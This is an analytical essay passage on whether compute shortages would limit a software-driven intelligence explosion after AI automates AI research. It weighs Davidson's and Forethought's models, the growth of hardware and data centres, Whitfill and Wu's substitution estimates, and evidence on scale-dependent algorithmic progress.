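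The column for 1,000 times the labour is close to the starting point of Forethought's simulation, where AI provides 30 × 30 = 900 times the labour of the human researchers it replaces. At that level the formula gives a pace of 2 for ρ = −1 and 30 for ρ = 0, almost exactly the simulation's range for the initial speed-up. The simulation's median of 8 matches a ρ of about −0.25. Davidson and Houlden reached their range another way, but anyone who accepts their median has already allowed for a considerable shortage of compute at the start.

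The ceiling also depends heavily on compute's weight, α, which Davidson treats as less important. With unlimited labour, the formula reduces to α^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if α is one-half, 243 if it is one-third, and 7.6 if it is two-thirds, the value that *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses. The Gemini researcher's guess, which was an offhand remark, would imply an α of about three-quarters at this ρ, and so a ceiling a little above 4.

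### What a ceiling does to an explosion

When the pace of research is near a ceiling, the extra labour from each doubling of software efficiency hardly raises that pace, while each doubling still takes more research than the last. Progress must then slow, however high the returns to software research (r) are.

Progress can start to slow well before its pace reaches the ceiling. At ρ = −0.2, doubling labour from 1,000 to 2,000 times its present level raises the pace by only 14%, from 10.4 to 11.9 times today's. The next doubling of software would then be quicker than the last only if it needed less than 14% more research, which requires an r above 5. Here r measures the returns when thinking and experiments grow together. Davidson and Houlden's highest figure for it, before any of their reductions, was about 4. So at ρ = −0.2, progress after automation would be fast but already slowing.

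It could still be fast enough to matter a great deal. Suppose that software efficiency doubles every six months today, that r is 2, and that automation immediately raises research to the ceiling and keeps it there.

| Ceiling | Software gain in the first year | Equivalent at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (ρ = −0.2) | About 540-fold | 4.5 years |
| 5.7 (ρ = −0.4) | About 24-fold | 2.3 years |
| 2 (ρ = −1) | Less than 6-fold | 1.3 years |

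The gains are smaller than the ceilings suggest because ideas get harder to find during the year. With a ceiling of 32, software would improve a little less than fourfold in the second year, which is about today's rate. The company would get a burst of several years' software progress in one year, then return to roughly its old pace until it had more chips. Whether the burst produced superintelligence would depend on how far those few years of progress could take AI beyond human researchers. With a ceiling of 2, there would hardly be a burst. If software accounts for half of recent AI progress, as Forethought assumes, doubling its pace would only make up for compute no longer growing.

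### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ is probably higher in AI research than economists find elsewhere, which would make compute less of a bottleneck. One of his reasons is that economists' estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any precise ceiling, but the formula could be wrong in either direction so far outside the data.

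Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because, as the economist Chad Jones has suggested, firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI systems to reorganise research within days or weeks. That is plausible for plans and code, but finding a way to do AI research with fewer experiments may itself take experiments. Davidson also mentions a toy example in which unlimited AI researchers do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, which shows that thinking can in principle replace compute. This would not help in practice, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment itself.

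Researchers might get around a shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments. A company that can learn the same thing from a model a tenth of the size can run ten times as many tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. But they also warn that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at increasingly large scales. According to Epoch AI, a review of past work found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If small experiments are enough, that could defeat the whole objection that computing power will run short, but nobody has shown that they are.

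**Better choice of experiments.** Abundant researchers could think harder about which ideas to test, design more informative tests, stop failing runs early and remove waste throughout the software. Davidson points out that a washing-machine factory has much less to gain from such effort, so estimates from manufacturing probably overstate the bottleneck. I have found no good answer to this from the sceptics, but the gains have a limit. If nine-tenths of a company's experiment compute now goes to tests that teach it nothing, even perfect choices would make its research only ten times as productive.

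Davidson argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the number of experiments can grow along with the labour even if the supply of chips is fixed. Eth and Davidson similarly argue in a paper for Forethought that efficiency gains could progressively shorten both experiments and training runs.

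But the models worth experimenting on also improve. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1% as much compute as the largest training run. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company that trains its next model on the same chips gets a more capable model, but an experiment at 1% of that scale takes as many chips as before, so the company can run only the same number of useful experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, because efficiency gains apply equally to both.

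Davidson replies that if this argument were right, software progress would already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments close to the frontier, yet software progress didn't slow down. This is useful evidence, but it has weaknesses. The number of researchers also grew, which may have made up for the drop in experiments. The world total may also be the wrong measure, since a leading company could have increased its own compute fast enough to keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before. Finally, the trend may have changed. Epoch AI finds that growth in training compute has slowed while companies have continued to build infrastructure, which leaves more compute relative to the size of a training run.

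**Other routes.** The formula assumes that research is limited by its weakest link. Davidson suggests that superintelligence may need only one successful route out of several, such as better tools built around existing models, or models that generate data to train their successors. A company would choose whichever route needed the least compute. This reasoning is sound, but generating training data also takes compute. A route that needs little compute also has to lead all the way to superintelligence, or another such route has to be available where it stops.

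**Implausibly low ceilings.** At ρ = −0.4, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would make software progress less than six times as fast. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and doubts any below 30, based on what AI researchers told him they could do with abundant labour. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. If they were right, better human researchers alone would exceed the ceiling at ρ = −0.4.

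These are guesses about a situation nobody has seen, but the formula is less strange than it looks. At ρ = −0.4, researchers doing a tenth as much work as today's would progress about a quarter as fast, and those doing ten times as much would progress 2.4 times as fast. The returns to labour decline gradually and don't stop at the current level. A ceiling of 2 is much harder to believe, because it would mean that even unlimited intelligence could at most double the rate of progress today's companies get from their chips.

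Another reason to doubt a very low ρ is that, with a fixed amount of labour, the formula would also put a ceiling on what extra compute could achieve. Compute for AI experiments has grown far more than the research workforce since the early 2010s. If ρ were very low, companies should by now have more chips than their researchers can use, but they keep buying more. This argument works well if K means raw compute, but it is much weaker if K means the number of near-frontier experiments, because companies then need more chips every year just to keep K from falling.

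### The probability Davidson reaches

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute probably won't stop an explosion early on but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He says that it makes little difference which value in this range is correct until labour has grown to about 100,000 times its starting level. This seems to understate the effect of ρ, because with 1,000 times the labour, the pace is already three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at ρ = −0.2.

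Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks, though he calls the numbers very tentative. He defines an explosion as effective training compute growing by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware. In the example above, a ceiling of 32 allowed a gain of less than three orders of magnitude in the first year, and raising r to 4 would still leave it at a little over four. Reaching five orders of magnitude within a year would require a ρ closer to 0 than −0.2, a smaller weight on compute, or software that already improves much faster than one doubling every six months.

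Davidson and Houlden would count five orders of magnitude as about five years of AI progress at the recent pace. Davidson's estimate is therefore compatible with their later simulation, which gave a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten years. His estimate is also closer to the sceptics' view than their argument suggests. Epoch AI calls a software-only explosion unlikely by default but doesn't rule it out, and Davidson says he isn't sure he disagrees with its conclusion. Attempts to measure ρ in AI research itself have not settled the matter. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two versions of the formula to data from four AI companies and got opposite answers.

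## The view that new hardware will arrive fast enough to matter

The arguments so far mostly hold the stock of chips fixed to see how far software could go by itself. But companies add chips every month, and they have already ordered much of what they will install over the next two years. People who take the third view therefore think progress to superintelligence need not rely on software alone or wait a long time for new factories. Some new hardware will arrive between automated AI research and superintelligence anyway, and AI may speed up the supply of more.

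### Three feedback loops

The fullest account of how AI could speed up hardware is a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. It divides Good's loop into separate loops according to what the AI improves. The first two views differ over the software loop, which has the shortest cycle, especially when companies use post-training instead of training a new model.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the thinking at the companies that design chips and invent ways to make them, such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which builds the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Existing factories then make better chips, which can run more AI researchers to improve the chips again. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Forethought estimates that making enough new chips to match the existing stock would take about 12 months, based on how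 quickly Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling. A company could equip a single large training run sooner by giving it a bigger share of the new chips. Better manufacturing machines take longer than better designs, since ASML has to build them and chipmakers have to install them.

In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. They produce more chips, which are used to train better AI, and that AI designs better robots. This loop is the slowest to start because it depends on new factories.

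| Loop | Slowest step in a cycle | Chance that progress accelerates | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Producing a new stock of chips (many months) | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude |

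These chances assume each loop runs alone. Forethought gives about 75% for the software and chip technology loops running together and about 90% for all three, and calls the numbers very rough.

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. In the past, computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of the resources devoted to hardware research, an r of about 5, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 for software. Forethought expects a lower figure for automated research, because AI would add thinking without adding laboratories and equipment, and because progress gets harder near physical limits. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, so any improvement in their design would accelerate growth, unless raw materials become scarce faster than innovation can compensate.

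Forethought thinks chips of the present kind could get about 100 times better, and that a further 10,000-fold improvement would require technology close to Landauer's limit, a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. The energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers has improved by about 34% a year, and at that rate the first hundredfold gain would take about 16 years. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence is only a few years, AI would have to make chip technology improve several times faster for it to transform that gap.

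Forethought describes three ways the loops might combine. In the gradual scenario, neither software nor chip technology is enough to accelerate progress, so AI improves at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until robots and factories begin to multiply. In the bumpy scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further acceleration has to wait for hardware. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the other two loops before software progress runs out. The bumpy scenario is close to what Davidson expects if compute stops a software explosion after a few orders of magnitude. In that scenario, neither of the first two camps would be entirely right, since AI might become clearly superhuman on existing chips and still need an industrial expansion to go much further.

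### How long each step takes

Nvidia's record gives a rough idea of how long a new generation of chips takes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI systems. Nvidia's V100 was the most prominent chip from 2019 to 2021. The A100 began to take over in 2021, and the H100 began to spread in 2023 and passed half of total performance by July 2024. New generations came about two years apart, and each took a year or more to become the most common chip. Design is mostly thinking, so AI could shorten it considerably, but engineers would still have to test the results in physical experiments.

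Chip factories take longer to build. SK Hynix, one of the largest makers of memory chips, is building a $13 billion plant that will not start operating until 2030, according to the Czech news report *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz, 2026).

Data centres take less time. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a site will start operating 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network.

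The wait for electricity varies most from place to place. The property company JLL estimates that a new 50-megawatt data centre would wait about 8 years for a grid connection in London and 10 in Amsterdam, according to Archdesk (2026), which sells software to construction firms. Companies partly avoid these queues by building elsewhere. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that they are planning gigawatt-scale sites in states such as Texas, which has abundant natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles.

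| Step | Time at present | What more intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| New generation of chips | About 2 years | Most of the design work, less of the physical testing |
| Producing a new stock of chips | 7 to 12 months | Some of it, by getting more chips from existing factories |
| Chip factory | Several years | Planning and scheduling, and construction once robots are good enough |
| Data centre | 1 to 3.6 years | Planning, ordering and fitting out |
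| Grid connection | Up to 8 or 10 years in crowded markets | The choice of site and the design of on-site power |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody has yet seen how automated researchers would change these schedules. The lower figure for producing a new stock of chips comes from newer data than Forethought had. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures.

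### How fast hardware is growing

Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and early 2025, because the number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Hardware costs grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and power needs by 2.0. The largest system in March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. The data cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The trends have since continued or sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

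As of November 2026, the largest site by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Colossus 2 follows at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three is uncertain. Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity. If power needs had kept doubling every year from Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025, the largest site would have needed about 950 megawatts by November 2026, including cooling, which is less than New Carlisle needs with cooling.

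The five largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 would together need about 9.1 gigawatts. The biggest, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, would need 2.3 gigawatts. Pilz and colleagues calculated that a single leading supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if growth continued. They expected that companies could supply the two million chips and $200 billion it would also require, but thought power would be the main constraint. Companies might get around that constraint by spreading a training run across several sites.

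The planned sites also suggest that growth could slow a little. In a list published in June, Epoch AI expected the record for computing capacity at a single site to rise from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling about every ten months rather than every seven. No site on the list was due to break the record between July 2026 and October 2027. But the list may be incomplete, because a company that can build a site in under two years still had time to start another.

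Spending has grown almost as fast as power. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). For 2026 they plan to spend $720–740 billion, about 77% more than in 2025. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that they spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, or about half the recent growth rate. Spending may grow faster at other companies. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, mainly on its Colossus sites, up from $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Financial Times.

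### What limits the supply

Chipmakers talk about the memory shortage more than any other. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation, and expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last into 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), a Russian news report. A Samsung executive said that newer kinds of HBM need larger pieces of silicon with more layers, so a factory can make fewer of them. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, partly because new plants take so long to build.

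These companies profit from high prices and from investors' belief that high prices will last, according to TechRadar's *Supply shortage to persist through 2030* (2026). But in July, some investors were already asking whether chipmakers' expansion could cause an oversupply, according to Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*. Supply can also keep growing during a shortage, just not fast enough to meet demand, so AI companies could keep expanding quickly while paying more for each chip.

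Electricity limits where companies can build data centers and how many of their planned projects they complete. Epoch AI calculates that 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of the UK's, so the largest expansions are easier in the United States and China. Announced capacity is a poor guide to what companies will finish. Sightline Climate, a research firm cited by Archdesk, counted about 16 gigawatts due for completion in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction at the time.

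Money could become a limit too. According to Fitzgerald, the four largest spenders had $62 billion of free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) over the past year, down 70% from the year before. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Epoch AI concluded in its study of Anthropic's buildout that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But spending can't keep growing by 77% a year for long unless companies that have used up their own cash borrow, sell shares or earn much more from AI. Oracle already expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 financial year, after adding 7 gigawatts of data centres over the next few years, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

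### Hardware already on order

A forecast of the gap between AGI and superintelligence has to separate two kinds of new hardware. Companies have already ordered the first kind, and it will arrive whether or not AI ever automates research. The second kind would exist only because AGI designed it, built it or persuaded investors to pay for it.

The first kind is large. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin. Some of this is for energy and inventory, and the payments are spread over many years, but the total is more than five times what the company plans to invest in 2026. Samsung has sold 60–70% of its memory capacity under long-term contracts, and SK Hynix has done so for more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Meta will lease data centres in Texas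 from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029, which together will cost $41 billion to build.

Planned capacity can still arrive late or not at all. Microsoft spent about $45 billion in the third quarter instead of the $50 billion it had expected, because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late. OpenAI withdrew from a planned expansion at Abilene after construction had begun, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*.

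If a company decided to build a data centre on the day AI took over its research, the project would usually take one to three and a half years, and a chip factory would take longer. Unless AI shortened those times, nearly all the hardware that arrived in the first year would come from decisions people had made earlier. If the gap between AGI and superintelligence lasted five years, most of the new hardware could come from decisions prompted by AGI.

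Ordinary growth in the stock of chips would make little difference to a fast software explosion. The stock grows by about half in four months and 3.3-fold in a year, while software in such an explosion would improve by several orders of magnitude. Chip growth matters much more if the sceptics are right that compute limits research. In the formula for the shortage, the ceiling on the pace of research is proportional to compute, so tripling the number of chips triples the ceiling.

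The earlier example, in which automation immediately raises research to its ceiling, shows how much new hardware could matter. The table compares two years with a fixed stock of chips to two years in which a company's stock grows as fast as the world's has.

| Ceiling on the pace with today's chips | Gain in effective compute, fixed chips | Gain in effective compute, growing chips |
|---|---|---|
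| 32 | 2,100-fold | 370,000-fold |
| 5.7 | 78-fold | 12,000-fold |
| 2 | 14-fold | 1,700-fold |

The extra chips directly contribute a factor of 11, and the additional research they allow accounts for the rest of the difference. With a ceiling of 32 and a growing supply of chips, software still improves about 18-fold in the second year, so progress does not fade as it does when the supply is fixed.

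The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high. They assume that every new chip allows more useful research, which may be wrong if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If the extra chips added nothing to research, the three gains would be about 22,000-fold, 850-fold and 150-fold. Even then, the chips already on order would do more for progress than they would in a software explosion, and a shortage of compute would be more likely to delay progress by a few years than to stop it.

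### Factories and permits

Critics of the hardware view can accept all of this and still doubt that AI would speed up the buildout, because a planning committee that meets once a month won't meet more often for a more capable applicant. *Where are all the data centers*, an article in Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, describes projects that have spent long periods in permit disputes, and others whose owners call them operational when only one phase is running. Owners' claims of this kind affect Epoch AI's estimates less, because Epoch looks for cooling equipment in satellite images and counts the power each site can draw now separately from what its owner plans.

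Forethought's estimates of the chance of acceleration don't address this objection, because they explicitly exclude regulation and conflict. The 80% for chip production is therefore the chance that the loop would accelerate if neither interfered.

The most important reply is that factories working at human speed have recently tripled the world's AI compute every year. The objection is a reason to doubt that AI will raise this rate, but it doesn't show that the amount of hardware will stay fixed between AGI and superintelligence.

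People also sometimes build data centers faster than typical schedules suggest. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes xAI's own account that it opened the first Colossus site in 122 days in 2024, after being told it would take 24 months. The company saved time by using an old appliance factory in Memphis instead of putting up a new building. Epoch AI's record of its second site, Colossus 2, begins in late February 2025 and shows the equivalent of 280,000 H100s there by mid-October. People did this without AGI, and AI planners might be able to repeat it at many sites at once. They might also run out of suitable buildings, generators and electricians. A single company can take these from slower competitors, but that won't work if the whole industry speeds up at once.

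Permits are harder to speed up, because the delay often comes from people who don't want the project. Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a Stargate site, has banned future data centres, and OpenAI's Michigan site faces local opposition. An AI system could quickly prepare a flawless application, but the town could still refuse it. The AI could also help a company find a more willing town or design a power supply that doesn't need the grid, but companies already do both.

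The objection is strongest for chip factories. Some gains don't have to wait for new ones, because existing factories can make better chip designs or switch from other goods to AI chips. Samsung is already switching capacity from ordinary memory to HBM, and its analysts expect worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. After AGI, investors might fund a much larger shift within months, but this could happen only once, and further growth would need new factories. AI would then have to cut construction from years to months, which probably requires capable robots as well as better plans. Forethought expects physical work to be the last part of the chain that AI automates.

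Permits will also matter more in some countries than in others. Forethought thinks an explosion involving all three loops would be more likely than the other kinds to involve countries such as China and the Gulf states, which can expand industry quickly and regulate it less. If towns in the United States and Europe refused new sites, some of the buildout would probably move elsewhere, though that would take time and governments could restrict chip exports.

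## Whether thinking can replace experiments, and whether small-scale findings hold at large scale

New chips arrive gradually, so for the first months after AI takes over research, it would have to work with roughly the chips already installed. How much it could achieve depends partly on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, and on whether experiments on small models, which need fewer chips, show what will work on large ones.

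### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution, in AI research itself. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how companies respond to prices. A company minimizing its research costs will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in that relative price leads to about 2% more compute per employee. If σ is close to zero, the company can barely substitute compute for employees, so the ratio hardly changes. Their estimate of σ is the slope of this relationship, after allowing for permanent differences between the companies. They had to piece together most of the data.

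| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu obtained it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Total headcount from PitchBook, a financial data company | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings, salary websites and news reports for the rest | Many figures are estimates for one typical grade of researcher |
| Price of compute | Rental price per operation of the chips each company probably used | The mix of chips is partly guesswork, and companies own many of their chips |
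| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models, added up by year | A year without a major model repeats the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | The ratio comes from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The figures for research compute are the weakest. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio from the one Whitfill and Wu used. The error wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, because it would shift every observation equally, but if the ratio changed, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong.

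Two versions of the formula for how labour and compute combine were fitted. One counts the raw compute available for research. The other counts how many experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest training runs, so in that version a useful experiment needs more compute as those runs grow.

| What the formula counts | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for doubtful data |
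|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all. If labour and compute have equal weight, 1,000 times as much labour would make research about 330 times as fast at the other estimate, a σ of 2.58, and no faster at a σ of zero.

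Whitfill and Wu also work out when a software-only explosion is possible. If σ is above 1, the returns to software research, r, only have to exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, or 2 when the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires each further proportional gain in software to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because a constant staff of human researchers could then have caused an explosion too.

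### Why one assumption reverses the answer

An invented example shows how the same spending can support both estimates. A company spends $1 million on staff and $1 million on compute. Some years later, compute costs a quarter as much, wages haven't changed, and the company spends $1 million on staff and $2 million on compute. Each employee now has 8 times as much compute after a fourfold change in relative prices, which implies a σ of 1.5.

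But suppose the largest training runs have also become 8 times as large. The company can then run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and each costs twice as much. The number of experiments per employee hasn't changed even though their price doubled, which implies a σ of zero.

Similarly, compute became much cheaper relative to wages at the four companies, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. If the price of compute is the relevant one, they seem to have readily substituted compute for labor as it got cheaper. If the price of an experiment is the relevant one, they seem to have depended on experiments enough to keep buying them as they got more expensive.

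The estimate near zero also can't reflect companies running more or fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run never changes in their data. The estimate depends on whether, at a given level of training compute, companies employed fewer people when labour became relatively more expensive. They didn't, but a fast-growing AI company has many reasons to keep hiring that are unrelated to whether people can replace experiments, such as new products and customers.

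The estimate for raw compute uses better data but fails a simple check. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change σ, yet it moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu report that the contrast between the two versions persisted in other checks. They also warn that wages, prices and the companies' choices may influence one another, and that four companies over a few years are a small sample.

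Davidson's preferred range for σ, from 0.83 to 1, is more than two standard errors from both estimates, even using the larger standard errors. This doesn't show that he is wrong, because the standard errors don't account for the choice between the two versions, which matters more than anything else in the analysis. Whitfill and Wu also treat all labour as the same. Their data can show what happened when companies hired more people, but not what would happen if every researcher became much faster or more perceptive.

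The data do support the narrower conclusion that the answer depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Whitfill and Wu's frontier version includes a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, which they assume stays fixed. If AI researchers could learn from models a thousandth the size of frontier models what people now learn from models a hundredth the size, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. Even with σ near zero, research could then speed up until it ran short of experiments again.

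### Advantages that grow with scale

Whether small experiments can replace large ones depends on how the savings from new methods change as models grow. Some methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, so one small test is enough to measure their value. Others save a larger proportion as training runs grow, so a small test understates their value and may even make them look harmful.

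The clearest example is the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It was introduced in 2017 and replaced an older design called the LSTM. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how quickly each design's prediction error falls as training compute (C) grows, excluding error that no amount of training can remove. The remaining error is proportional to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, so it falls faster for the transformer.

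With these exponents, halving the error takes about 1,700 times as much compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. Even if the LSTM had been ten times as efficient in a small test, the transformer would have overtaken it by the time the error had halved.

Some methods solve a problem that small models don't have. Multi-query attention, for instance, reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. Its benefits were therefore not obvious until models grew, according to Henry Josephson's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI.

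Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produced the recent reasoning models, may be another case. A model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models rarely succeed at hard tasks. James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, makes this point in its *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026). He thinks the benefits of this training probably grow with scale, but says nobody has measured how quickly.

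### How much past progress depended on scale

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LSTMs of similar size, then extended the trends to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 operations. They also removed individual improvements from a modern transformer to see how much compute each saved.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Gain at 2023 training scale |
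|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× |
| Other improvements, assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. For a training run of 10^16 operations, a millionth of the 2023 scale, progress over the whole period was only about 20-fold. That is a doubling about every two and a half years, compared with about every 11 months at the 2023 scale.

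The smaller improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues tested four changes made to the transformer since 2017. Removing them one at a time suggested that together they made the design 3.55 times as efficient, but removing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. An AI company that multiplied the gains from many separate experiments could therefore badly overestimate its progress.

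*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed much less progress to the transformer. It estimated a gain of 7.2 times (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress in the period it covered. But it used a single figure for models of very different sizes. It also found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared. This would make sense if the transformer's advantage kept growing as companies trained larger models, so that the effect of one old discovery looked like a series of new ones.

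The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate by a factor of at least 10,000. Making the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger moves the total to between 485 and 35,860, even when they keep the curves fixed at a point they measured. Ho, writing for Epoch AI about an earlier version of the paper, called this kind of extrapolation heroic. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have on transformers.

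The conclusion that most of the gain depended on scale is more robust, since it holds under all the variations Gundlach and colleagues tried. It may even understate the role of scale, because they assume that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of a model for each word, double efficiency at every scale. Tillman cites two other studies in which the gain from these designs grows with scale. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at 10^20 in the other.

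### Whether small experiments could have found these methods

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab asked which advances needed a lot of compute before anyone could see that they worked. They traced how several families of language models changed between generations and sorted the methods by whether they appeared in models of all sizes or mainly in the largest. They then tested some of the methods on a model with 165 million parameters, about a tenth the size of the full GPT-2.

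Three methods that help at every scale made a test model about 3.5 times as efficient. According to earlier studies, methods that need a lot of compute, chiefly the transformer and its descendants, brought gains of 10 to 50 times or more. Josephson thinks such methods account for perhaps 99% of the total gain to date, so a fast software explosion would require finding more of them.

This estimate is weaker than it sounds because the sorting relied partly on which models had used a method, and large companies may have used it first for other reasons. Also, nearly all the large gains come from one discovery and its offshoots.

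A method can become more valuable with scale and still be easy to find in a small experiment. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer trained with 10^15 operations is already 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. One H100 could in principle perform that many operations in a few seconds. Researchers testing tiny transformers would have underestimated how much compute the design would save at larger scales, but they would easily have seen that it was better than the LSTM.

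Much of the evidence that progress depended on scale comes from the study by Gundlach and colleagues, which extrapolated from small experiments. Its final runs took three days on eight chips of a type Nvidia introduced in 2017. If the extrapolation is right, small experiments can reveal which of two designs will perform better at a much larger scale. A sceptic of small experiments therefore can't easily rely on this study without accepting that they worked here. The sceptic could fairly reply that the researchers knew in advance which designs to compare, whereas automated researchers would have to pick out an idea as important as the transformer from thousands that look equally modest.

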